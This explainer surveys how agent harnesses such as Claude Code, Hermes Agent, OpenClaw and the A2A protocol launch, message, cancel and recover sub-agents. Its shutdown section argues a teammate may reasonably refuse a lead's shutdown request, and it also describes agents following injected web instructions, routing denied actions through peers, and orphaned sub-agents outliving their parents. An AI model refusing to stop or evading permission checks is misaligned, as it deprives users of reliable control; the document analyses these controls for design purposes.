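Anthropic recommends a team when the workers benefit from reading one another's findings. In its example, an app exits after one message, and five teammates each investigate a different cause and try to disprove the others' theories. Anthropic argues that a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, but gives no measurements to support this. It recommends sub-agents or a single session for sequential tasks or edits to the same file, and warns that a team uses significantly more tokens.

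| | Sub-agent | Teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting context | A task from its caller, plus the conversation if it is a fork | A task from the lead, without the lead's conversation |
| Result | A final report to its caller | A final answer, sent with a notice to the lead |
| Who assigns work | Its caller | The lead, or the teammate claims a task itself |
| What it can create | Sub-agents, up to a depth limit | Sub-agents, but no teammates |
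| After a restart | Claude can resume it | Lost, if it ran inside the lead's terminal |

### How a name turns a sub-agent into a teammate

Claude, the model in the lead session, creates both kinds of worker with the same `Agent` tool. If the user has enabled teams, Claude can add a `name` to the call as a readable handle for messaging the worker later. In an interactive session with teams enabled, Claude Code launches a named worker as a teammate without asking the user to confirm.

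Claude may name a worker without being told to, so a team can form when the user only wanted ordinary help. This is easy to miss because sub-agents and teammates appear in the same panel. A named worker stays a sub-agent if the call makes a fork or if the call itself requests isolation, meaning a separate copy of the project's files.

That exception does not apply when a user requests isolation in the file that defines a type of sub-agent. Anthropic notes that the switch still happens in this case, and that the resulting teammate works in the main session's directory. For example, a user might define a `refactorer` that always edits its own copy of the code, then find it editing the original because Claude gave it a name.

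A user can turn the behaviour off by setting the variable to `0`. The change takes effect from the next worker Claude names. A project's settings or an organisation's policy can turn the behaviour back on.

### How a message reaches an agent

Claude sends messages with the `SendMessage` tool, addressing the recipient by name or agent identifier. A message to a finished sub-agent can resume it with its full history, so this one tool covers the functions that OpenAI splits between `send_message` and `followup_task`. This removes the risk of a message sitting unread in a finished agent's mailbox, but a message meant only as a note may start a new run.

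If Claude has been writing to `tester` and a newer agent takes that name, the harness refuses Claude's next message to `tester` and reports which agent now has the name. Erlang does not check registered names this way.

Teammates receive messages through files. Suppose the lead tells a teammate called `security` to look only at the login code:

1. The lead calls `SendMessage` with the name `security` and the text.
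2. The harness adds the message to the teammate's mailbox, a file at `~/.claude/teams/{team-name}/inboxes/security.json`.
3. If the write succeeds, the harness reports the message as sent. If the write fails, perhaps because the disk is full, the lead receives an error and nothing is sent.
4. When the harness reads the mailbox, it checks every entry against the message format. It reports malformed entries as errors, deletes them and delivers the others.
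5. The teammate receives the text with a notice that it came from another Claude session and not from the user.

"Sent" therefore means only that the message has been written to disk. Anthropic does not say whether the sender finds out if the harness later deletes the entry as malformed.

According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.207 a single malformed entry caused an error every second and blocked the whole mailbox until the user deleted the file. Claude Code now checks entries when it reads them, which fixed the fault. Shutdown requests use the same mailboxes, so the fault would have blocked those too.

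The mailboxes are text files on the user's computer, so a user can inspect them while the team runs, unlike the encrypted messages in OpenAI's system. Claude Code deletes the mailboxes along with the rest of the team's directory when the session ends, so anyone investigating afterwards has to work from saved transcripts.

### Results, failures and waiting

When a teammate finishes its turn, it automatically sends the lead an idle notice containing its final answer, so the lead does not have to keep checking on it. If an API error ended the turn, the notice states that the teammate failed and includes the error.

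The harness gives similar notices about sub-agents. It marks a background sub-agent as failed if an API error ends its run, and passes the sub-agent's last output to Claude. If a sub-agent reaches a turn limit, the harness labels the output as partial. Because the harness adds these labels, they do not depend on the sub-agent reporting that it stopped early. Like Erlang's exit signals, they cannot show whether a sub-agent skipped work in a run that ended normally.

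Claude Code has no equivalent of OpenAI's `wait_agent`, which waits on a mailbox. A parent can wait for a foreground sub-agent, but in interactive sessions on the user's machine, the default settings remove that option for nearly all sub-agents. Not having a mailbox wait avoids the deadlock that `wait_agent` can cause over HTTP, but the lead may start doing its teammates' work itself. If that happens, Anthropic suggests telling the lead to wait for them.

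Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes another form of notice, for sessions the user starts independently. Claude can ask one of them to report once when it next becomes idle or exits, much as an Erlang process can monitor another. The request expires after 12 hours, and Claude then learns that no notice came. A session receives messages from other sessions between tool calls, so they never interrupt a running tool.

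### Finding teammates and tasks

Every team has a configuration file that lists each member's name and identifier, and the agent type if the lead specified one. Teammates can read this file to find one another. Claude Code updates it when members join, go idle or leave.

An ordinary sub-agent that has `SendMessage` starts with a list of the other named agents in the session. This list can go out of date because nothing adds agents that Claude names later. The `ListAgents` tool can supply a current list, but background sub-agents don't get that tool. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes an earlier, more limited design in which sub-agents reported only to their parent and could not talk to each other.

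Teammates find work on a shared task list. The lead adds the tasks, and each is marked pending, in progress or completed. A task can depend on others, and no teammate can claim it until those are completed. After finishing a task, a teammate can claim the next available one. The harness uses file locking during claims so that two teammates cannot take the same task.

The first free teammate to claim a task gets it, even if another has already read the relevant code, because the harness, unlike a Contract Net manager, does not compare teammates first. The lead can prevent this by assigning the task to a specific teammate.

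Sessions running newer models lack the tools for the shared list by default, according to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which he checked against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November. Teams in these sessions coordinate through messages alone, without the lock or the enforced dependencies.

### Limits on nesting and number

By default, sub-agents can be nested up to three layers below the main conversation. The harness doesn't give sub-agents at the third layer the `Agent` tool, so they have to do their tasks themselves. If Claude tries to create another sub-agent when 20 are already running, the call fails and returns an error message with an instruction not to retry. A user can change both limits.

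Anthropic changed these limits during 2026. The cap of 20 requires version 2.1.217 or later, and Anthropic warns that releases before 2.1.219 lack some limits or have different defaults. Both versions came shortly before releases that Anthropic (2026) dates to 3–7 August, so an installation last updated in the spring may not enforce these limits.

The cap of 20 running sub-agents does not apply in every case. A resumed sub-agent counts toward the cap, but Claude Code does not check the cap before resuming it, so the number running can exceed 20. Sessions that use the ultracode feature are exempt. A session can create any number of sub-agents in total, and teammates do not count toward the 20. Anthropic sets no hard limit on team size and suggests starting with three to five teammates.

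Developers who run Claude Code from their own programs can also limit spending. In Anthropic's example, the harness ends the run once its estimated cost, including the cost of sub-agents, reaches $5. This limits a long series of short-lived sub-agents that could otherwise continue without exceeding the limits on depth and concurrency.

Spending matters more with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says delegates more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard instructions tell the model not to create sub-agents unless asked. Anthropic says this instruction only influences the model's behavior and advises developers to set the enforced limits as well.

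### Requests to stop and orders to stop

To end a teammate's session, a user can tell the lead, for example, "Ask the researcher teammate to shut down". The lead sends a shutdown request, and the teammate either approves it and exits or rejects it with an explanation. The user can also stop the teammate from the panel without going through either model.

| Action | Who takes it | Effect | Needs the worker's agreement |
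|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown request | The lead | The teammate exits, or explains why not | Yes |
| `Escape` in a teammate's transcript | The user | Interrupts the current turn | No |
| `x` on a teammate | The user | Stops the teammate | No |
| `TaskStop` on a sub-agent | Claude | Stops the sub-agent, though a message can resume it | No |
| `x` on a sub-agent | The user | Stops the sub-agent and blocks Claude from resuming it | No |

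A teammate may have a good reason to refuse a shutdown request. Suppose it is renaming a function that appears in twelve files and has changed seven. If it exits now, the program will not run. The lead may not know this, because the task list shows only that the task is in progress. If the teammate explains why it is refusing, the lead can ask again once the other five files are done.

The same procedure would have helped in the code-review example, where the parent cancelled reviewer `c` on a guess after a long silence. Reviewer `c` could have replied that it had found two missing tests and was writing the third. The parent would still have had to judge whether to believe the reply.

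However, a shutdown request depends too much on the agent it is meant to stop to be a good safety stop. A teammate may refuse because it has misunderstood its task and treats it as urgent, or because it is following hostile instructions from a web page. Even a teammate that agrees to shut down finishes its current model request or tool call first, which Anthropic warns can take time.

The shutdown request can also fail before the teammate reads it. The lead has to send it, the write to the mailbox has to succeed and, in one permission mode, a classifier has to allow it. The request resembles FIPA's quit, and the direct stop from the panel resembles FIPA's destroy. A user who is worried about what a teammate is doing should therefore stop it from the panel instead of asking the lead.

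A direct stop may not be permanent either. The user can lift the block on a stopped sub-agent by resuming it from its transcript. Anthropic describes no such block for teammates. When Claude messages a teammate that ran inside the lead's terminal and is no longer running, the harness brings it back with its saved conversation, and the documentation lists no exception for teammates the user stopped. It is safer to end the whole session, since this kind of teammate cannot continue after the lead's process ends, or to tell the lead not to contact the teammate again.

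### Why a message cannot give consent

Claude Code asks the user for permission before certain actions, such as editing a file or running a command. Permission prompts from teammates appear in the lead's session, but the lead's model cannot answer them. A message from another agent never counts as the user's approval, regardless of its content.

Agents can still direct each other under this rule. A sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal instructions, including mid-task corrections. For example, a lead can tell a teammate to delete the old test files, and the teammate may try, but the user still sees a prompt if the deletion needs permission.

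Anthropic also forbids a teammate that was denied an action from passing it to another teammate to get around the denial. Its page on independent sessions says that Claude is likewise instructed never to ask another session for something that was denied in its own. If Claude fails to follow that instruction, the harness still applies the receiving session's own permission rules. That second protection may be missing if the user has switched prompts off for the whole team.

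In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. It also reviews every message between agents before delivery, including shutdown requests, and can block it. If one agent writes that the user has approved something, the classifier treats the claim as untrusted. Anthropic's pages on teams and messaging give no error rates for this review. Wrongly blocking a message could delay a correction or a request to stop. If the classifier lets through a message it should have blocked, only the other checks can catch the problem.

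When an ordinary sub-agent finishes in auto mode, the classifier reviews its work and its final report before Claude receives the report. Anthropic excludes teammates from that review. A worker becomes a teammate if Claude gives it a name while teams are on, so the classifier reads that worker's messages but doesn't review its finished work.

Because the harness treats sub-agents' reports as untrusted, Claude Code also scans the final report for text written to look like an instruction from the harness, which a sub-agent may have copied from a web page. It inserts a backslash into such text so that Claude reads it as ordinary text. It also adds a warning if the report mentions settings that would turn off permission prompts. The scan does not judge whether the text is malicious, and it never removes anything.

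By default, an independent session that runs without permission prompts holds incoming messages until the user approves them, unless the sending session identifies itself as also running without prompts.

### Plans approved without a reader

In Claude Code's plan mode, an agent can read files but cannot edit them until its plan is approved. If the lead creates a teammate while in plan mode, the teammate also starts in plan mode. It investigates, writes a plan and sends the lead a request for approval. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without review by the lead's model.

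Automatic plan approval seems inconsistent with the rules on consent. The harness does not let a lead approve the deletion of one file on the user's behalf, but it approves, in the lead's name, a plan to rewrite an authentication module that nobody has read. Anthropic calls plan approval "the designed exception" to the rule that the user approves teammates' requests.

Permission prompts limit the damage from a bad plan. Soldani explains that after approval, the teammate takes on the lead's permission mode, or the ordinary mode with prompts if the lead is still in plan mode. The user can refuse individual edits when prompted. But each prompt shows only one change, so a user may approve many reasonable edits without seeing that the plan behind them was wrong.

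The prompts can also disappear if the user later switches the lead to a mode that accepts edits automatically. A teammate in the same terminal then switches too, even if its own status bar still shows the mode with prompts. Soldani points out that changing the teammate's mode does not restore the prompts, so the user has to change the lead's.

By November, users could get a running teammate's plan reviewed by manually putting the teammate into plan mode. The lead's model, rather than the user, then reads the plan and approves or rejects it. Soldani recommends that users who want to approve a plan themselves keep the planning in the lead's session, where the plan comes to them.

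### Failures that Anthropic documents

Teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. Anthropic advises users to check the work and correct the status, or to have the lead remind the teammate. A developer can also run a script whenever an agent marks a task complete and reject the change if, for example, the tests fail. This catches tasks marked complete too early, but the script doesn't run for tasks that are never marked.

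The lead can make the opposite mistake and decide that the team is finished while tasks remain. Teammates may also stop after an error instead of recovering. The user has to notice both problems. The panel is of limited help because it hides idle teammates 30 seconds after every agent has gone idle. Hidden teammates are still running and can receive messages, but a user who sees an empty panel could easily think they have gone.

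Two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* confirms that teams do not give members separate copies of the project, so the lead or the user has to divide the files among them. The lock on the task list does not protect the files that teammates edit.

Resuming a session brings back the lead's conversation but not the teammates that ran inside its terminal. The lead may then send messages to teammates that no longer exist, and the user has to tell it to create new ones. The task list remains on disk, so a new teammate can find the remaining work, possibly including a task that a lost teammate had claimed and half finished. Unlike these teammates, ordinary sub-agents can be resumed by Claude after a restart, because Claude Code saves their transcripts.

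A user can instead use the program tmux to give each teammate its own terminal pane, so that all the agents are visible at once. However, a tmux session may remain after the lead's session has ended, which is a local form of the orphaned sub-agent. The lead is no longer there to end it, so the user has to list the tmux sessions and end the leftover one by hand.

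## Hermes Agent and OpenClaw: cancelling, losing and recovering sub-agents

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw are open-source harnesses that people can use through chat services such as Discord. Both run sub-agents in the background. Their documentation describes in detail what can happen between a request to stop a sub-agent and when it stops. It also covers sub-agents that outlive their parents, never report that they have ended, or are running when the harness restarts.

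### What Hermes reports after a cancellation

In Hermes, a plugin (an add-on program) can launch a sub-agent during an agent's turn, then use a handle to check, redirect or cancel it. Nous Research's developer documentation, *Public Subagent Lifecycle API*, lists nine states that the harness can report for the sub-agent. It does not specify every transition, but the names imply an order. A sub-agent starts as `PENDING`, becomes `STARTING` while the harness sets it up, and is then `RUNNING`. It ends as `SUCCEEDED`, `FAILED` or `INTERRUPTED` unless the plugin cancels it, in which case it becomes `CANCEL_REQUESTED` and normally ends as `CANCELLED`. The harness returns `UNKNOWN` if the handle is malformed or forged.

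Calling `cancel` returns `CANCEL_REQUESTED` because the child is still running. The harness interrupts it at the next safe boundary between passes through the agent loop, which a slow tool call can delay by minutes. Hermes reports that the child has ended only after a call to `wait` or `result` finds it in a terminal state. The child's model cannot refuse cancellation, whereas a Claude Code teammate can refuse a shutdown request.

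The child may also finish before it reaches the boundary. If it is already writing its final answer when the cancel request arrives, the run could end as `SUCCEEDED`, so a parent should not assume that `CANCEL_REQUESTED` will lead to `CANCELLED`. Once the child reaches a terminal state, its result no longer changes, so repeated requests for it return the same answer.

When a parent sends a correction to a child, Hermes reports it as queued rather than delivered. If the child finishes without reading it, Hermes includes the text in the completion notice, with a note that it arrived too late. The parent can then send the correction again as a new task. In OpenAI's Responses API, by comparison, a message can remain unread in a finished agent's mailbox.

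### An email sent during a cancellation

Suppose a parent uses a plugin to launch a child to email a customer a price quote, and the user then notices that the price is wrong. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, Hermes denies sub-agents its `send_message` tool to prevent side effects on other platforms. But a child that inherits the parent's terminal access can still send the email with a script.

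| Time | What happens | What the parent's context contains | What the child's context contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The child runs the script | The child is running | The call to the script |
| 2 s | The mail server accepts the email, but the script has not yet returned | The child is running | The call, without a result |
| 3 s | The parent cancels and receives `CANCEL_REQUESTED` | The harness has the request | The call, without a result |
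| 5 s | The script returns "sent" | The harness has the request | The email went out |
| 6 s | The harness stops the child at the boundary | The harness has the request | Nothing more, because the loop has ended |
| 7 s | The parent calls `wait` and receives `CANCELLED` | The child has stopped | Nothing more |

At 5 seconds, the parent has no evidence that the email went out, and the child has no evidence that the parent is cancelling it. `CANCELLED` is correct at 7 seconds because the child has stopped. But if the parent treats `CANCELLED` as evidence that the customer never received the quote, the parent will give the user false information.

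The child's partial result may not correct this. When Hermes stops a child started with its ordinary `delegate_task` tool, the parent receives the last text the child wrote before the stop as the summary. Here the child wrote nothing after the script returned, so the summary could be a sentence saying that the child is about to send the quote. Hermes also keeps a timestamped log of each such task, including the tool calls and their results. The parent, or a person, would need to open the log to find that the script succeeded.

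Cancellation ends the loop that produces the child's actions, but it cannot recall the email, which by 3 seconds is already on a mail server that Hermes does not control. The parent can only compensate, for example by sending a second email that withdraws the quote. A forced stop at 3 seconds would have left the parent worse off, because killing the script would also have removed the script's confirmation. A forced stop at 1 second, before the server accepted the email, could have kept the email from going out. But the parent cannot see when the server accepts a message, so it could not tell whether the stop had come in time, and trying again might send the quote twice.

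A check that prevents the mistake has to come before the script runs. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an operator approve any action that cannot be undone. The paper comes from Argonne National Laboratory, where agents help run X-ray instruments. It also advises against reporting a cancellation as complete without confirmation. If a response is ambiguous, it recommends that the harness check the outcome with the service that carried out the action before trying again. This advice is extrapolated from experience with individual instruments, not from a trial across the whole facility.

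### How other harnesses confirm a stop

Zeph, another open-source agent system, changes a child's handle to `Canceled` as soon as the parent cancels, before the child's task detects the cancellation. In the email example, the parent would read `Canceled` at 3 seconds, while the script was still running, so a replacement started then would overlap with the old child.

Docker avoids this confusion by giving each task a `done` field separate from its status. The field becomes true only when the task's execution has exited, so a stopped task can still show `done: false` while it shuts down. The parent can call `wait_background_agents` to wait for a group of tasks, and the result contains `all_done: true` only if all of them have exited. These can include failed and stopped tasks, so the parent still has to check each status. If the wait is cancelled or reaches its time limit, which is five minutes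 by default, the unfinished tasks continue.

In Cloudflare's agent framework, each child has its own database, and the parent can stop a child in two ways. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes `abortSubAgent` as an immediate forced stop that keeps the database. The child restarts the next time the parent requests it by name. `deleteSubAgent` stops the child and erases the database, so a later request for the same name creates an empty child. Aborting suits a stuck child whose earlier work is still useful. Deleting would be a poor choice for a child that might have sent an email, because it also destroys any record the child kept of what it did. Neither call returns a status to the parent.

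A small library for the Pydantic AI framework lets the parent choose between cooperative and forced cancellation. Vstorm's *Task Cancellation* recommends cooperative cancellation when a task is taking too long or its requirements have changed. This lets the child return partial results, but it works only if the child checks for the request. A child that never checks would need forced cancellation.

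### Orphans and cascading cancellation

If a harness stops a parent but not its children, the children become orphans. They keep using tokens and may change files, and their reports go to an agent that no longer exists. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervisor is terminated, and recommends that a shutdown signal pass down to them.

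Tirea's *Sub-Agent Delegation*, from the documentation of an agent framework, describes this kind of cascading cancellation. If a parent calls `agent_stop` on a researcher that has created two readers, Tirea automatically cancels the readers too. Each run's record identifies the run that created it, so the framework can find a run's descendants. Each live run also has a cancellation token, a signal for its code to stop. Tirea also guards against stale completions, such as a report from a reader's earlier attempt that arrives after a newer attempt has begun.

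When Hermes stops a child that is waiting for workers of its own, it interrupts the workers first and adds their partial results to the child's, so the parent receives both. OpenClaw also cancels children still waiting in a queue. Otherwise, a grandchild could start work after the user had stopped everything above it.

A cascade can fail partway. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, the `/stop` command reports how many children it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. If OpenClaw cannot confirm that a running session is the one in its records, it reports that it found the run but did not kill it. The user may then have an orphan to investigate, but OpenClaw avoids stopping a newer session that has taken the same name.

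Children should not always stop with their parent. A parent may delegate a long task and end its turn so that it can do something else. OpenClaw leaves children running when their parent finishes normally, yields or times out, and cancels them only after an explicit stop. Erlang's links make a similar distinction, since a normal exit does not end the linked process. Leaving children running after a timeout is harder to justify, because the user may have meant the time limit to cover the whole job.

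Whether stopping an OpenClaw session also cancels its sub-agents depends on the command. Sending `/stop` in the chat cancels the session's active tree of sub-agents. `chat.abort`, a command available to other programs, cancels them only if the caller names a particular run. Otherwise, it stops the session's own work and leaves the sub-agents running.

A child may start work that runs outside the agent tree. Stopping agents in OpenClaw does not end commands they deliberately started with `background: true`. In Cloudflare's framework, a child can start a workflow, a separate long-running job that the parent does not automatically list or control. Hermes terminates the background processes a child leaves behind, such as a test server, unless the child first hands them over to its parent. If the child reports that the server is still running, Hermes adds a notice that it has terminated the server.

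### How OpenClaw delivers a result

An OpenClaw parent creates a child with `sessions_spawn`, which returns a run identifier as soon as the harness accepts the launch. If the parent needs the result before it can continue, it calls `sessions_yield`, which ends its turn, and the child's result arrives as the next message. Ending the turn avoids the kind of deadlock that OpenAI's `wait_agent` can cause over HTTP. OpenClaw tells agents not to poll a child just to find out whether it has finished.

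Because the harness pushes the result to the parent, a child can finish successfully but its result may not arrive. OpenClaw therefore tracks delivery separately from completion, and its *Sub-agent slash command* warns that "Queue acceptance is not delivery." If the parent is busy, the result waits until its current turn ends. OpenClaw retries a failed delivery for up to 30 minutes, first after about 15 seconds and later at intervals of up to five minutes. If every attempt fails, it keeps the result and marks the delivery as unresolved. OpenClaw's status display may therefore include a child that has stopped running but whose result is still waiting to be delivered.

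OpenClaw has also stopped telling the parent that a child succeeded just because it ended normally. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* gave the status of a normal ending as "completed successfully". The newer wording is "completed; ready for parent review", followed by an instruction to verify the result before deciding whether the task is done. Whether the parent checks the result still depends on its model.

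### Runs that never report an end

A child may disappear without reporting that it has finished, for example if its process crashes. Its record then has a start time but no end time, like the record of a child that is still working. If OpenClaw counted every such record as an active child, a few crashes could use up the parent's allowance and prevent it from creating more children.

OpenClaw handles this with a stale-run window. The harness stops treating an unfinished run as active after two hours, or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. The run then no longer counts toward the parent's allowance, delays a parent waiting for its descendants, or appears in the list of active children.

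The rule can exclude a slow child that is still working. In September 2026, OpenClaw applied it to every unended run, according to an earlier version of *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. A child that had been working for three hours without a time limit could drop off the list while it was still editing files. By late October, OpenClaw had added an exception for runs of any age, which keep counting if the process reading the record can verify that they are still executing. A process that has only the saved record cannot check this. OpenClaw warns that its counts do not prove that a child is alive.

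OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*, an older page, labels some of these cases `lost`, meaning that the task's session has been missing for more than five minutes. The label is useful because `failed` would imply that OpenClaw had detected an error, when it has only detected that the session is missing.

Hermes checks background children for progress instead of relying mainly on elapsed time. It looks for new text from the child's model, another call to the model or a move to a different tool. If nothing changes for 450 seconds between turns, or for 1,200 seconds inside a tool call, Hermes interrupts the child and gives it 120 seconds to stop. A child frozen inside a tool could therefore remain for 22 minutes before Hermes stops waiting, marks it `stalled` and frees its place. The stuck code may still be running after that.

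Earlier versions of Hermes stopped every child after a fixed time, at first five minutes and later ten. Nous Research removed that default because it kept stopping them in the middle of long reviews and research tasks. The monitor fixes that problem, but a child that makes steady progress on the wrong task never triggers it. For that case, Hermes separately limits each child to 250 passes through the loop by default, and labels the result as truncated when a child reaches the limit.

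### Recovery after a restart

After a restart, Hermes does not resume a child that was running. It records a child started with `delegate_task` as `unknown`, because it cannot confirm which of the child's side effects happened. If a plugin started the child, an attempt to reconnect returns `RECONNECT_UNAVAILABLE`, and Hermes does not start a replacement. If a `delegate_task` child had already finished, Hermes can deliver its results after the restart because it saves them to disk, but it keeps the results of a child started by a plugin only in memory, for one hour.

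OpenClaw resumes interrupted children from their saved transcripts. In May, a restart of the Gateway, the central process that runs OpenClaw's sessions, could lose results that were waiting for delivery. By September, the Gateway saved those results and automatically resumed recently interrupted children, even if it had crashed before marking them as interrupted. If the same child needed recovery repeatedly within a short time, OpenClaw stopped resuming it, much as an Erlang supervisor stops restarting processes after too many restarts.

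The October version adds conditions for resuming a child after a restart. OpenClaw first confirms that the person or program behind the original request still has the necessary permission. A child that the user stopped before the restart stays stopped. A resumed child checks tool calls whose outcomes are uncertain before continuing, though OpenClaw does not explain how.

In the email example, if the Gateway crashes just after the mail server accepts the quote, the child's transcript contains the call to the script but no result. The resumed child could check the sent-mail folder before trying again. With services that offer no such record, neither the child nor the harness can find out whether the action succeeded.

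Tirea takes a middle course by allowing a system to require an explicit decision to resume or stop before anything continues, when its records still show a run as running after an interruption. Waiting for this decision delays recovery, and the quality of the decision depends on the evidence available to whoever makes it.

Automatic recovery suits a sub-agent that only reads files, because little is lost if it repeats a search. For a sub-agent that sends emails or makes payments, Hermes's `unknown` status is the safer default, because it prompts someone to check before the work is repeated. A harness could support both and choose between them based on the sub-agent's tools.

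A related problem is that the harness can abandon a sub-agent when the parent's turn ends. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) announced background runs that avoid this by keeping an owner after the turn ends. They also survive when the harness removes the parent from memory.

### Limits on new children and undelivered results

Undelivered results can accumulate if, for example, a chat service is down while sub-agents continue to finish. In September, OpenClaw warned the operator when 25 results were stuck and blocked all new sub-agents at 50. It kept the block in place, rather than deleting results to make room, until the operator had retried or dismissed enough of the stuck deliveries. Accepting less new work because a later stage has fallen behind is called back-pressure.

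By late October, OpenClaw had removed the block and kept the warning at 25. One broken chat connection can no longer prevent unrelated work from starting. But agents can keep spending money on results that nobody receives, and only an operator who sees the warning will know. A stuck delivery now expires after seven days, and OpenClaw stops retrying it. The operator can still read the result unless OpenClaw's normal clean-up has removed it.

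OpenClaw also loosened its limit on concurrent sub-agents. In September, one queue ran at most eight at a time. Since then, each session that creates children has had its own limit of eight, so a busy session no longer holds up the others. A separate limit allows each session five active children, and by default the tree can be five levels deep. If every agent used its full allowance, one main session could have

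5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

active descendants. A tree of that size is unlikely, since hundreds of agents would each have to decide to delegate five tasks, but these defaults do not prevent it. All the sub-agents also share the resources of one Gateway process, and OpenClaw states that its limits do not cap the total number running there.

Hermes limits depth more strictly. It allows ten children at once by default, but those children cannot create their own unless the user raises the depth limit. Nous Research warns that three levels with three children each can produce 27 agents working at the same time, and that each further level multiplies the cost.

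## The Agent2Agent protocol: finding and using agents run by others

In the designs described so far, one person or company controls both the parent and its sub-agents, so the harness can start a child and force it to stop. The harness has no such control over agents that someone else runs. For example, a travel company's agent can ask a hotel chain's agent to book a room, but it cannot create the hotel chain's agent, read its context or end its process.

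The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for this situation. An A2A client, here the travel company's agent, creates a task on the hotel's server. It can then send messages about the task, follow its progress and ask the server to cancel it. The protocol has no operation for creating or stopping an agent. The hotel's agent exists before and after the task, much like a contractor in Contract Net.

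### Origins and adoption

Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a potential rival, merged into A2A in August 2025. Ghumare's two-part developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. In August 2026, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced that the project was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, still under the Linux Foundation's governance.

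Version 1.0 still seemed to be current in November, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list a 2 November release that supports A2A 1.0.0. A client must name the protocol version it uses in every request, because a server assumes the previous version, 0.3, if none is given.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) counts only five users among 22 AI firms. Both figures could be right, since an organisation can support a standard without running any agents on it.

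### A booking from card to cancellation

Suppose the travel agent knows only the hotel chain's domain name. The log below shows a possible exchange, with shortened state names. The client sets `returnImmediately` on both of its messages.

```
1  GET   /.well-known/agent-card.json   -> the hotel's Agent Card
2  choose an interface                  -> HTTP+JSON, version 1.0
3  log in                               -> access token
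4  POST  /message:send                  -> task-7c2, SUBMITTED
         "Book a double room, 4 to 7 May"
5  GET   /tasks/task-7c2                -> INPUT_REQUIRED, "Which city?"
6  POST  /message:send                  -> task-7c2, WORKING
         task-7c2, "Lisbon"
7  POST  /tasks/task-7c2:cancel         -> task-7c2, CANCELED
```

The client first fetches the Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on the hotel's domain. The card describes the agent and its skills, and lists the agent's addresses and the login methods it accepts. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample card with three interfaces, JSON-RPC, gRPC and HTTP+JSON, which encode the same operations in different ways. The provider lists them in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. The travel agent supports only HTTP+JSON, so it uses the third.

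The card lists the login methods but contains no credentials. The client gets credentials outside the protocol, for example from a login service, and sends them with every request. The server must authenticate each request and then applies its own rules about what the client may do.

At step 4 the server creates the task and chooses its identifier, which the client uses to refer to the task from then on. The server may answer a simple question with a plain message instead of a task, in which case the client has no task to follow or cancel.

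The specification contradicts itself about when `SendMessage` returns. One passage requires it to return immediately, but another makes it wait by default until the task has ended or needs something from the client. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and warns that it suits a five-second answer but not a twenty-minute job, because the connection may time out. After a timeout, the task may still be running even though the client never received its identifier. Version 1.0 added `ListTasks`, which lets the client look for the task.

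At step 6 the client answers the agent's question by sending a message with the task's identifier. The protocol allows, but does not require, an agent to accept further messages for any unfinished task. Once a task has ended, the server rejects new messages about it, and the client has to start a new task. The client can give the new task the same context identifier so that the agent can draw on the earlier conversation. In OpenAI's Responses API, by contrast, `followup_task` can put a finished child back to work.

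### Three ways to follow a task

The client can learn about progress in three ways:

- **Polling.** The client calls `GetTask` from time to time. This works even behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections, but the client learns of a change only when it next asks.
- **Streaming.** The server keeps a connection open and sends each update in order. If the connection breaks, the task continues.
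- **Notification.** The server sends updates to a web address that the client registered. It must try at least once to deliver each update. It may send duplicates, and it may give up after repeated failures.

Streaming and notification are optional, and the card states whether the agent supports them.

The client cannot rely on receiving every message, because it may miss some while disconnected from a stream, and the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history. If the hotel's agent mentions only in a status message that the room is non-refundable, the travel agent may never find out. A2A Protocol therefore advises agents to return results as artifacts, which are outputs stored with the task.

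`ListTasks` returns only tasks that the client has permission to see. It lists tasks rather than agents, so unlike OpenAI's `list_agents`, it cannot show a tree of workers. If the hotel's agent hands the payment to another company's agent, the hotel's agent becomes the client for that new task, and the travel agent's list normally won't include it.

### Task states and failed cancellations

Version 1.0 defines nine states, four of them terminal:

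| State | Meaning | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The server has acknowledged the task | No |
| `WORKING` | The agent is working on it | No |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more information | No |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs a credential or an approval | No |
| `COMPLETED` | The agent reports success | Yes |
| `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | Yes |
| `CANCELED` | Cancellation ended the task before completion | Yes |
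| `REJECTED` | The agent decided not to do the task, possibly after starting it | Yes |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | No |

A server refuses a cancellation with `TaskNotCancelableError` if the task has already ended. The specification also allows an agent to not support cancellation at some stages of a task. For example, the hotel's agent might refuse while a payment is going through. The server returns `TaskNotFoundError` if the task does not exist, if the client has no access to it or if the server has deleted the task's record. Cancelling is idempotent, meaning that repeated requests have the same effect as one.

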